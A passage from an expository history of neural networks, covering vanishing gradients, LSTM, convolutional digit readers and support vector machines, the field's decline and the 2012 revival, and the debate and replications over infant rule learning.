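| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.17 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Raising the weight makes the memory more resistant to noise but also weakens the signal. This happens because any memory that resists noise has to pull small disturbances back toward the resting value. A small change in an early input is one of those disturbances, so its effect dies away too. Halfway between the resting values, the factor is above 1 and the signal grows, but the slightest noise there pushes the unit toward one resting value or the other.

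A shrinking error signal limits what a network learns even if it never reaches zero. A weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from every time step, and the recent ones far outweigh the distant ones, so the network keeps learning short-range patterns but not long-range ones.

### The latch experiment

Bengio and his colleagues tested this on a very simple memory task. One tanh unit received a sequence of 20 inputs and then had to output 0.8 for one class of sequence and −0.8 for the other. Only the first three inputs depended on the class, and training could set these to any value. The rest were noise. The solution is to make the early inputs strongly positive for one class and strongly negative for the other, and to keep the feedback weight above 1.

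Bengio and colleagues ran backpropagation 18 times for each combination of noise level and starting weight. It seldom succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight small. They then fixed the noise variance at 0.2 and the weight at 1.25, so that training could adjust only the early inputs. Success became extremely rare as they lengthened the sequences. They also tried other training methods on this task and two harder ones. Simulated annealing, which searches by random moves, did well on all three tasks but needed about ten times as much training as the other methods.

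Five years later, in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) helped to show how peculiar the latch task was. They picked all three adjustable numbers at random between −100 and 100 until a set worked. This took six guesses on average, with sequences of more than 500 steps, against 1,600 trials for the methods of 1994. Guessing worked so quickly because getting the signs right was almost enough, and three numbers have only eight combinations of signs. It is hopeless for a network with many weights, so nobody proposed it as a method. The result supports the diagnosis of 1994, because good solutions were plentiful and gradient descent still missed them. But failure on the latch task is a poor guide to how hard a realistic problem would be.

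Rohde and Plaut made the related point that the words between two dependent words in a sentence usually have some bearing on them, unlike the inputs between the clue and the answer in the latch task. After "dogs who", for example, the next verb is more likely to be "chase" than "sing", so remembering "dogs" immediately helps a network predict the next word, and the network can extend its memory a step at a time. The vanishing gradient is therefore a smaller obstacle for sentences than the latch task suggests. It is still a serious obstacle for paragraphs, where a name may matter again after a hundred unrelated words.

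### Long short-term memory

Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). Its central part is a memory cell that feeds back to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and has no S-shaped curve in the loop. In simplified form,

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

where c is the content of the cell, g is the new material on offer and h is what the rest of the network receives. The gates i and o are sigmoid units with weights of their own, so they learn when to be near 0 (shut) and when to be near 1 (open). A small change in c_{t−1} changes c_t by the same amount. The factor per step is 1, and 1 multiplied by itself a thousand times is still 1.

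Suppose such a network reads "boys who Mary feeds see girls". At "boys" the input gate opens and the cell stores a 1, for plural. The input gate stays shut during "who Mary feeds", so the cell still holds the 1. The output gate opens at "feeds", so the network can use the 1 to predict "see" rather than "sees". If the prediction is wrong, the error travels back along the cell at full strength to the step where the network read "boys".

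The cell avoids the dilemma of 1994 because it uses an input gate to keep noise out, instead of a resting value to which it returns after a disturbance.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that their network could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. In their comparisons on artificial tasks, it succeeded more often and learned much faster than Elman's network, backpropagation through time and other methods. One common test places a finite-state grammar inside a frame, so that a letter near the end of each string must match one near the beginning. *Long Short-Term Memory*, a Willamette University page with the same title as their paper, says that Elman's network cannot learn this grammar, an older method sometimes learns it after about 100,000 strings, and the 1997 network always learns it, usually after about 10,000.

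Gradients that grow out of control needed a separate fix. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) recommended scaling the whole gradient down whenever its size exceeds a limit.

### The same problem in deep networks

A recurrent network unrolled over 20 steps is 20 layers deep, so the analysis also applies to ordinary networks with many layers, as Bengio and colleagues noted. Four later changes eased the problem in those networks.

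The simplest remedy, which Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio recommended in 2010, was to set the size of the starting weights according to the number of connections each unit has. A unit that adds up 100 inputs needs smaller weights than one that adds up ten if signals are to keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer, both forward and backward.

Rectified units, which came into wide use around the same time, output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their slope is 1 when that input is positive, so only the weights shrink or grow the error passed back through them. The network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition used rectified units.

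Residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2015, add a layer's input to its output, so each block computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). The block's slope is then 1 plus the slope of F. If the slope of F is 0.05, 50 blocks multiply the signal by about 10⁻⁶⁵ without the added input and by about 11 with it. Residual connections apply the idea of the memory cell across layers instead of time steps, and the Microsoft group used them to train a network of 152 layers.

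Attention instead shortens the error signal's path by linking the words in a transformer directly. An error at "see" reaches "boys" in one step, however many words lie between them. The signal still has to pass through the transformer's layers, and residual connections carry it through them.

### How much of the stall it explains

The vanishing gradient is a good explanation of why networks stayed shallow. Anyone who added layers in 1990 was likely to see results get worse, with no sign of the cause. The problem also held back connectionist models of language, which could not handle much more than single sentences.

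The vanishing gradient does not explain why people gave up on shallow networks. A network with one hidden layer did not have to pass errors back through many layers, and two of the four products in use at the time of the DARPA study had no hidden layer. The problem also played no part in the psychological dispute, since Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection would have applied even to a network with perfect memory.

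The dates are further evidence that fading signals were not the main obstacle. The network of 1997 should otherwise have ended the stall, at least for speech and text, but it remained a specialty for about a decade. Google did not rebuild its translation service around it until 2016, by which time there were far more examples to train on and much faster chips. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues, who worked with Schmidhuber, trained a network with five hidden layers to read handwritten digits, and it misread only 0.35 percent of the test images. They used plain backpropagation and tanh units, and of the four changes above they adopted only a sensible choice of starting weights. Unlike the researchers of 1990, they had a graphics processor and a program that kept making new training examples by distorting the old ones.

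## Digit reading at Bell Labs and the move to other methods

Reading handwritten digits was also the main commercial success of neural networks in the 1990s. A group at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in New Jersey trained a network on zip codes in 1989. By the end of the 1990s, a system built around that network's successor was reading at least a tenth of all bank checks in the United States, but most machine learning researchers had moved on to other methods.

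### Shared weights

An ordinary network with a hidden layer is badly suited to images. With a few hundred pixels and a hundred hidden units, the first layer alone has tens of thousands of weights, and more weights generally require more examples. The design also doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbors, so the network would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

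Yann LeCun, who joined Bell Labs in 1988, dealt with both problems in a design called the convolutional network. Each hidden unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. The units form groups that each cover the whole image. All units in a group have the same weights, so the group detects one feature, such as the edge of a stroke, wherever it occurs.

A row of seven pixels is enough to show the effect. Six units each take input from two neighboring pixels, with a weight of −1 on the left pixel and +1 on the right. A second layer then averages the six outputs two at a time, which blurs the exact position.

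| Pixels | Outputs of the six units | After averaging in pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0 | ½, −½, 0 |
| 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, −½, 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, ½, −½ |

When the stroke moves, the outputs move with it but keep their pattern. In the second row, the averaged outputs are the same after a shift of one pixel, though a shift to the right would have changed them. The six units have 12 connections but only two weights to learn, whereas connecting every unit to every pixel would take 42 weights. The only change to backpropagation is to add up the corrections for all the connections that share a weight.

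LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network by back-propagation on 7,291 handwritten digits from mail passing through the Buffalo post office and 2,549 printed ones. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 different weights, and training took three days on a Sun workstation. It misread 3.4 percent of new digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, which works out to an error rate of about 4.6 percent on those.

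The network's error on handwritten digits fell to 1 percent when it could reject 9 percent of them. This was the more useful result, because a post office can pass doubtful cases to a person. The figure is slightly optimistic, because the group used the test digits themselves to decide how doubtful a digit had to be before the network rejected it. On the other hand, about half of the network's mistakes without rejection were on digits that an earlier program had cut out of the zip code badly, and another quarter were on mislabeled digits.

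The result was also relevant to Minsky and Papert's worry about training time. The digit network had 256 input pixels and needed about 295,000 trials, compared with 45,200 for the PDP group's four-input parity network. Its designers noted that training had scaled far better than small artificial problems suggested, and thought the redundancy of real data had made learning quick.

### Reading checks

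By 1998 the design had grown into LeNet-5, which had 345,308 connections and about 60,000 weights. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that uses LeNet-5 to read the amount on a check. Handwriting does not come divided into digits, so the system finds the places where the amount might be and cuts the ink there in many alternative ways. LeNet-5 then gives each piece a penalty for every character it might be. The system discards sequences that are not valid amounts and chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. If a mark could be a badly written 4 with a penalty of 3, or two 1s with a penalty of 1 each, the system reads the mark as 11. The system thus relies partly on hand-coded procedures and a grammar of amounts.

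Banks considered such a system worth buying if it could read half of all checks with an error rate below 1 percent and leave the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business checks, this one read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. Its predecessor had read 68 percent correctly at the same error rate. NCR built the system into its check-reading machines, which banks began using in June 1996. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, estimates that it was reading between 10 and 20 percent of American checks by the late 1990s.

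### LeNet-5 against its rivals

LeCun and colleagues also compared LeNet-5 with other methods on MNIST, a collection of digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. It has 60,000 digits for training, and they tested the methods on 10,000 others.

| Method | Errors on test digits |
| --- | --- |
| One layer of weights | 12.0% |
| Comparison with the most similar training digits | 5.0% |
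| Ordinary network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Ordinary network, two hidden layers | 3.05% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% (1.1% in another version) |
| Support vector machine with knowledge of images added | 1.0%, later 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, trained on distorted copies as well | 0.8% |
| Three smaller convolutional networks combined, with distorted copies | 0.7% |

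These figures are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, so the best methods were nearly tied. The convolutional networks needed less computation. LeNet-5 used about 400,000 multiplications and additions to classify one digit, while a standard support vector machine used about 14 million. But Burges and Schölkopf soon made the support vector machine 22 times faster, with an error of 1.1 percent.

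For people who did not work with images, the important comparison was between the support vector machine and the ordinary network. Neither used the arrangement of the pixels, and the support vector machine made less than half as many errors. LeNet-5's advantage came from facts about images that did not help with sorting documents or medical records.

The ordinary network probably did badly partly because it was trained too little, though a researcher choosing a method in 1998 could not have known this. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reported an error of only 1.6 percent for a network with one hidden layer, trained without distorted copies. They suggested that the improvement might have come from a different measure of error and from faster computers, which allowed hundreds of passes through the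 data.

### How a support vector machine works

Vladimir Vapnik worked out the central idea of the support vector machine in Moscow in the 1960s and helped turn it into a practical method at Bell Labs in the 1990s. He was a colleague of Yann LeCun, who worked on the rival neural networks, and the two wrote *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), an earlier comparison of digit readers, with nine others. Alspector and Dietterich count the support vector machine among the results of the theoretical work in DARPA's neural network program, so the program may have helped to produce the networks' main competitor.

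Suppose the numbers 1 and 2 belong to one class, and 6 and 9 to another. Any boundary between 2 and 6 separates them. Rosenblatt's rule stops at the first one it finds, which might be 2.1, and would then put a new case of 2.2 in the same class as 6 and 9. A support vector machine puts the boundary at 4, as far as possible from the nearest example on each side. The distance to those examples is called the margin. Deleting 1 and 9 would not move the boundary, because it depends only on 2 and 6, which are called the support vectors.

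Classes in real data often overlap, so Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, allowed some training examples to fall on the wrong side of the margin. Each of these examples adds a penalty that grows with its distance from the margin, and the user chooses how heavily to weight the penalties.

A straight boundary still cannot solve XOR. The remedy is to replace the inputs with products of inputs, in this case all four products that can be made from x₁ and x₂. If off is −1 and on is +1, the products are as follows:

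| Inputs | x₁x₁, x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂x₂ | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 |

The two cases that need the same answer now have the same code, and a straight boundary separates them from the other two.

With 200 inputs and products of four or five of them at a time, there could be a billion products, but the machine never has to compute them. To find the boundary, it only needs one number for each pair of examples, which is the sum of each product from one example times the matching product from the other. With products of two inputs at a time, the examples (1, 2) and (3, 1) have the products (1, 2, 2, 4) and (9, 3, 3, 1), so the number is 9 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 25. Multiplying the matching original inputs, adding the results and squaring the total gives the same number, (1 × 3 + 2 × 1)² = 25. A function that computes this number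 directly from the original inputs is called a kernel.

To classify a new case, the machine applies the kernel to the case and each support vector, then takes a weighted sum of the results. This makes it a kind of network, as the title of Cortes and Vapnik's paper implies, with one hidden unit for each support vector, but it differs from earlier neural networks in how it is trained.

### Why researchers preferred it

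Finding the widest margin has a single solution and no false minima, so the same data and settings produce the same machine, whereas backpropagation gives a different network for each random start. Local minima were not much of a practical obstacle by then, though LeCun and his colleagues called it a theoretical mystery that they did so little harm. But having a single solution still made experiments easier to interpret. When a network did badly, the cause might be the data, the design, the learning rate or an unlucky start, and finding out which could take days.

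Support vector machines also came with guarantees. If the boundary separates all the training examples, the expected error rate on new cases is no more than the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. With 300 support vectors among 10,000 examples, this limit is about 3 percent. Cortes and Vapnik reported a ratio this low for a machine working with about a billion products. The number of products doesn't appear in the formula, which helps explain how the machine can avoid just memorizing its examples. No one had such an explanation for networks, and LeCun and colleagues found it "somewhat of a mystery" that large ones did well on new cases. But a limit of 3 percent doesn't help in choosing between methods with error rates of 0.8 and 1.1 percent.

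Support vector machines were also attractive because they had few settings. The user mainly chooses a kernel and a penalty for errors. The designers of LeNet-5, by contrast, chose the number and size of its layers, specified which of the six groups in one layer would feed each of the 16 groups in another, and lowered the learning rate four times on a fixed schedule. Simard and colleagues wrote that research on neural networks had slowed because people thought it took "arcane black magic" to get the best results from them.

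Few researchers had 60,000 labeled examples. According to LeCun, large data sets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. A study of gene activity in tumors might have several dozen patients and thousands of measurements for each. A large network could easily memorize so few cases, while the wide margin of a support vector machine gives some protection against this. The support vector machine was therefore a sensible choice for most problems that researchers had in the 1990s.

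### Probabilities in place of rules

Statistics was also displacing hand-written rules in the rest of AI. Expert systems had often attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated it in arbitrary ways. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, replaced these calculations with Bayesian networks, which he set out in a 1988 book. Each node in a Bayesian network stands for a statement, such as "the battery is flat", and the links show which statements affect the probability of which others. Bayesian networks are not neural networks, despite the name.

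Suppose a car's battery is flat one morning in ten, its tank is independently empty one morning in ten, and either fault keeps the car from starting. The car then fails to start on 19 percent of mornings, and on those mornings the probability of a flat battery rises from 10 percent to 10/19, or 53 percent. If the driver finds the tank empty, the probability falls back to 10 percent, because the empty tank already explains the failure. Under the rule "if the car does not start, suspect the battery", the conclusion would stand even after this discovery unless someone wrote another rule.

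Stuart Russell of Berkeley, quoted in Communications of the ACM, said that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted the probabilistic approach within a few years. Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which became the standard one, gave the approach special attention. Pearl's method kept some of the structure of symbolic AI, because people still decided what the nodes were and how they were linked.

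Speech recognition moved further from hand-written knowledge. The recognizers of the period looked for the words W that maximized

P(sound | W) × P(W),

where the first factor is how probable the sound is if the speaker said W, and the second is how probable W is in the first place. If the sound fits "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream" (0.5 against 0.4), but "ice cream" is a hundred times as common, then "ice cream" wins by 40 to 0.5. The usual tool for such calculations was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states and uses the probability of moving from each state to the next.

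IBM's group estimated its probabilities from a huge body of text, including 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could recognize speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. Fred Jelinek, the group's director, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Around 1992 statistical methods of parsing sentences overtook hand-written rules in language research, and by the end of the decade personal computers could take dictation.

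Connectionists had said that learning from examples could replace hand-written rules. In speech and language technology it did, but without neural networks.

### When the decline came

Accounts differ on when neural networks fell out of favor. LeCun says machine learning researchers had lost interest by the mid-1990s. Simard and colleagues, writing in 2003, say neural networks were extremely popular in the early 1990s and had been out of favor for about five years, which puts the decline nearer 1998. According to Communications of the ACM, however, computer scientists of the mid-1990s saw them as new and exciting. The head of an AI group at Manchester University said in 1994 that AI had perhaps three "islands of success", of which neural networks were the most recent. The university soon taught them in an ordinary second-year undergraduate course, and Russell and Norvig's textbook gave them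 one of its 27 chapters.

These accounts are compatible if they describe different groups, with specialists who had worked on networks since the 1980s beginning to leave just as the subject reached general computer science courses, which had ignored it for years. The timing of the rival method, support vector machines, also suggests a gradual change. In *Support vector machines* (1998), Hearst was still introducing the method to readers as an "interesting new racehorse", after seeing impressive results in sorting texts by topic. If LeCun is right about the mid-1990s, interest in neural networks was falling before most people had heard of support vector machines.

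The best-known evidence comes from the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), which neural network researchers had helped to start in 1987. In 2000 its organizers pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those that mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods (a way of approximating probabilities) were more likely to be. This doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced, since the stronger researchers may have moved to the newer topics. Either way, neural networks had lost their standing at the conference by 2000.

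Combined attendance at conferences across AI as a whole fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Since the fall began while enthusiasm for neural networks was still rising, these numbers mainly reflect the collapse of expert systems. The evidence as a whole suggests that interest in neural networks peaked around 1990, began to decline among specialists in the mid-1990s, and reached a low point around 2000.

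In 1998 a large share of commercial programs for reading text still used networks trained by backpropagation. In 2003 Simard and his colleagues at Microsoft set a new record on MNIST, with an error rate of 0.4 percent, by training a convolutional network on digits they had distorted to imitate the wobble of a hand. University research continued under Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, LeCun in New York and Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland.

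### The ImageNet result of 2012

Around 2003 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun began a campaign to revive interest in neural networks, with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. By 2007 they had attracted enough researchers to give the subject a new name, deep learning. Speech recognition was the first field to change. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft and within months matched a recognizer the company had been developing for more than ten years. Google soon put a similar system on Android phones.

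Convolutional networks set records in tasks such as detecting pedestrians, but according to LeCun, most computer vision researchers ignored them. Then Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. Their convolutional network, AlexNet, cut the error rate from about 25 percent to 16 percent. Within two years almost everyone in the field was using convolutional networks.

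AlexNet used weight sharing and backpropagation, as the zip-code network had in 1989, but with far more data and computing power. It was trained on 1.3 million images, about 130 times as many as the zip-code network. It ran on graphics processors, chips made for video games that can do many simple calculations at once. These chips could perform around a trillion operations a second, compared with ten million for a typical research workstation of the 1990s. A computation that took one week on the newer chip would have taken nearly 2,000 years on the workstation.

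AlexNet's 2012 result is strong evidence that a shortage of data and computing power, rather than a limit on what networks can learn, had held them back in recognizing images. It also fits the history of check reading, where Bell Labs had hundreds of thousands of labeled characters and a network was already good enough to sell. But the methods had also improved. Besides rectified units, AlexNet used dropout, which turns off units at random during training so that they do not depend too much on one another. Because data, computing power and methods had all changed, the 2012 result cannot show how much each contributed. The digit records of 2003 and 2010 are better evidence of this, because they came mostly from faster machines and artificially enlarged data.

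The support vector machine also lost some of its advantages as data sets grew in later years. It works by comparing pairs of training examples, and 1.3 million images make about 850 billion pairs. There are ways to avoid most of these comparisons, but backpropagation needs no such workaround because it can process the images one after another.

Vision researchers ignored networks that were already setting records, and scarce data and slow machines do not explain why. LeCun thinks software was part of the reason. Bell Labs' program for building networks did not become freely available until 2002, whereas Krizhevsky's team published its code and others could repeat the result at once. LeCun is not neutral, since he wrote the Bell Labs program with a colleague, but the speed of the change after 2012 supports his view. The neglect probably delayed the field by a few years rather than decades,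 because ImageNet first appeared in 2009 and graphics processors became easy to program for scientific work only around 2007.

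## Infants, abstract rules and the need for variables

Connectionism was still strong in psychology in the late 1990s, when machine learning researchers were leaving neural networks. Elman's 1990 paper on networks that processed one word at a time was the most cited in psycholinguistics in the first half of the decade. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had worked on the past tense with Pinker, thought these networks lacked the ability to learn abstract rules, which even infants have.

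Marcus thought these networks lacked variables. A variable is a placeholder that anything of the right kind can fill, like the x in y = x + 2. Pinker and Prince had complained that the past-tense network could not represent "any verb". Marcus wanted to show that a large class of networks had the same fault, and that people can learn rules with variables before they can talk.

### Two minutes of syllables

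In an experiment published in 1999, Marcus and three colleagues played synthesized speech to seven-month-olds. Some infants heard strings with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". Others heard ABB strings, such as "ga ti ti". Each infant heard 16 strings three times each, over about two minutes. The infants then heard strings of entirely new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Each test string repeated from a speaker behind a flashing light for up to 15 seconds, stopping early if the infant looked away for two seconds. Infants often attend longer to what is unfamiliar, so looking longer at the light during the pattern they had not heard before would suggest that they had noticed the change.

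| Experiment (16 infants each) | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer during the other pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. ABA against ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 |
| 2. The same, with sounds better controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 |
| 3. AAB against ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 |

In the first experiment, some ABA training strings had consonants in the order voiced, unvoiced, voiced, and so did the ABA test strings, so an infant could have learned that sequence instead of the ABA pattern. The second experiment ruled out this explanation. The third compared ABB with AAB, which both contain a doubled syllable, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing the doubling.

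Counting which syllables follow which could not help the infants, because none of the test syllables had occurred before. When Marcus gave Elman's network the same task, it could not predict how the new strings would end. Each new syllable had its own input and output units, and training had not prepared the network to use them. Coding syllables by features of their sound did not help either, because in the second experiment the training syllables were all voiced while the test syllables differed in voicing, so training had not included the contrast the network needed. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants have one mechanism for statistics and another for rules such as "the first item is the same as the third".

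### Numbers that all end in zero

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, had already given a general explanation of such failures, based on what he called the training space. If every input is a list of features that are on or off, the training space contains all combinations of the feature values that occurred in training, including combinations the network never saw. An input with a feature value that never occurred in training lies outside this space.

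*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), describes a network that learns to copy 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 and then receives 1111. The network generally answers 1110, whereas people who see the same examples nearly always answer 1111.

This happens because, in backpropagation, the correction to a weight leading into an output unit depends on that unit's own error and the activity of the hidden unit at the other end, not on the target or output of any other output unit. The first three output units learn when to be on and when to be off, but the fourth unit's target is always 0, so every correction pushes it toward staying off. The weights leaving the fourth input unit keep their random starting values, because each correction to them is proportional to that unit's activity, which is always 0 in training.

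Extra hidden layers do not solve this. Errors at all the outputs shape the hidden units, so the outputs influence one another somewhat, but the network must still learn the connections from the hidden units to each output separately. In a larger simulation, Marcus trained a network to copy ten-digit even numbers. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

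Marcus acknowledged that the network's answer is a sensible inference, because the last digit was 0 in every example, but objected that people infer something else. For the digits, the evidence about people came only from informal testing, but language provides better examples. English speakers can add "-ing" to any verb, including "outgorbachev", and anyone who has just learned the word "blicket" can complete "a blicket is a ...". Elman's network could not complete that sentence after training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip".

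Marcus tested whether the network failed because it lacked the lifetime of experience that people bring to these tasks. He first trained it to copy all the numbers, odd and even, so that it had used every digit. He then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers only, and it still could not reverse odd ones. Similarly, training Elman's network on sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help it complete "a blicket is a ...". Each unit needed training on the particular task.

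Some networks can follow rules. If a single unit represents a number by its level of activity, a connection with a weight of 1 will copy any number. A network like this that has learned to copy 2, 4 and 6 will also copy 7, but it cannot learn arbitrary pairs, such as names and telephone numbers. Marcus considered it an implementation of a rule. The argument was therefore aimed at eliminative connectionism, and at networks that use many units for each variable and learn each weight separately.

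### Did the rival models contain the rule?

Within a year of the infant experiment, researchers had proposed at least nine models of it. Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to report whether two syllables were the same. The network then distinguished the patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the program supplying the correct answers during training itself applied a rule: for all syllables x and y, output 1 if x = y and 0 otherwise.

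Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, replied that feedback based on a rule does not put a rule into the learner. Their network relied on similarities between stimuli, which a true rule would ignore. They also accused Marcus of stretching the word "rule" to cover whatever networks do. They were right that feedback need not put a rule into the learner, since a child can learn from a teacher without acquiring the teacher's knowledge in the same form. But the infants, unlike the network, had not been told which syllables matched. The model therefore showed what an infant could do with information about sameness, but did not explain where that information came from.

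McClelland and David Plaut suggested that perception gives familiar and new strings of syllables something in common. If an infant's hearing already registers whether a sound repeats the one before, then AAB is "same, different" and ABB is "different, same", whatever the syllables are. The infant can then learn the pattern statistically. They also pointed out that sounds could be coded relative to their neighbors. A string that goes from very loud to loud and one that goes from medium to soft both become "louder, softer", so a network can learn from what they share even if the original sounds do not overlap. The network could also learn this overlap in its hidden units.

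This is a good argument against concluding that infants induce rules. It supports eliminative connectionism less, because detecting sameness between any two sounds is just the kind of operation Marcus said a mind needs. *Relations between Variables* makes this point about a model with built-in units for comparing syllables. It makes a similar point about Thomas Shultz's model, which used one unit for each position in the string and represented syllables as numbers (1 for "ga", 3 for "li"), so that a single weight could copy any syllable.

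Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes came closest to matching the infants' performance without such an operation. They added a second hidden layer to Elman's network and froze the weights between the two hidden layers during the test. The network could not immediately predict how a new string would end. But it learned new strings faster if they followed the old pattern, because it only had to map the new syllables to hidden-layer activity it had already learned to use.

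Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao found a case in which this model and infants differed. After learning to treat "wo fe wo" like "ga ti ga", the model did better on "fe wo wo" than on "fe wo fe", apparently because it had learned that "wo" comes last. If infants learned the same way, they would find "fe wo fe" more surprising. Instead, infants looked longer during "fe wo wo", as they should if they had learned the ABA pattern.

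Marcus concluded that every model that fully captured the results contained an operation defined for all possible items. This could become true by definition, since even one weight is a rule if "rule" is defined broadly enough. But the claim also implies that, in practice, backpropagation in a standard network with separate units for separate items would not be enough, and the designer would have to add something that treats all items alike.

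### Attempts to repeat the experiment

The infant result became a textbook finding, and many studies extended it to pictures, tones and other patterns. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) combined the results of 63 experiments on 1,318 infants. The average effect was about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original three experiments. Results varied widely, and in some studies infants preferred the familiar pattern.

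Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) published the first exact replication in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeating the second experiment with its original recordings. They tested 96 Dutch infants in four laboratories and found no difference in looking time between the patterns.

In September 2026, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues published *ManyBabies 3*, a much larger study by 30 laboratories in 16 countries, with 650 infants aged five to twelve months in the main analysis. They fixed their methods and analysis in advance. On average, infants looked equally long during both patterns. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference extends only about 3 percent in either direction, whereas infants in the second experiment of the original study had looked 31 percent longer during the unfamiliar pattern. Age, exposure to several languages and the method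 of measuring attention made no detectable difference. Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant effect, about as many as would be expected by chance.

A rule that applies to any syllable should survive the new study's use of natural syllables with even pitch and length, even if these made the patterns harder to hear, and the Dutch study had used the original sounds. Looking times are probably not too crude a measure either, because an earlier project in the same series used similar methods and found that infants prefer speech directed at infants. Infants may still learn such rules in ways that this procedure does not reveal. Visser and colleagues mention continuing work that measures pupil size and brain activity.

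The 1999 experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that seven-month-olds learn abstract rules. The models that reproduced its results are also less valuable, whichever side proposed them. Marcus's argument about copying numbers is unaffected because it follows from how the networks learn. The observation that adults can use a new word in "a blicket is a blicket" does not depend on evidence from infants.

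### Building in sameness

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the technical claim. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) found that standard networks consistently failed to generalize patterns such as ABA to new items. Its remedy was to add units that compare two items feature by feature and output the size of each difference. If the items are identical, all of these units output 0, so they send the rest of the network the same signal for "ga" with "ga" as for "wo" with "wo". *Weight Priors for Learning Identity Relations* (2020) built in the comparison less rigidly, as a bias toward certain weights.

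A more general answer is to share weights, as LeCun's digit reader did. Suppose the same weight connects each input digit to the output digit in its position, and all the outputs have the same threshold. What the network learns from the first three digits of the even numbers then applies to the fourth, and it copies 1111 correctly. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) showed that convolutional networks can learn both identity and the distinction between ABA and ABB even when the test and training items have no features in common. Not all neural networks need such overlap, then, but the result supports Marcus's diagnosis, because sharing weights removes the independence that caused the failure.

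Transformers also share weights, applying the same ones to every word in the input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), describes parts of these networks that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. In "a blicket is a ...", such a mechanism matches the second "a" to the first and copies "blicket". It also works on repeated sequences of random words, so it does not depend on familiar phrases. The mechanism develops during training rather than being programmed, but attention gives the network the means to compare and copy. Language models also avoid the hardest form of Marcus's problem, because they divide an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces and so have no completely untrained units.

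### Bayesian models as a rival

By the 2000s connectionists in psychology faced a rival approach that also relied on learning from data. Bayesian models of cognition start with a set of hypotheses, which may be rules, categories or networks of causes. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, which the learner revises according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data.

For example, the training strings in the first infant experiment used eight syllables, which can form 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 strings of three. In 64 of these, the first and third syllables match. If all 512 are equally likely, the probability of hearing "ga ti ga" is 1/512. If the speaker is following the ABA rule, it is 1/64, eight times higher. Three such strings favor the rule by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 1. A learner who at first thought the rule 100 times less likely than no rule would then favor it by about 5 to 1. A list of the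 16 training strings would make the data even more probable, so the learner also needs a prior that favors short rules over long lists. Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum applied models of this kind to the infant experiments in *Three Ideal Observer Models for Rule Learning in Simple Languages* (2011).

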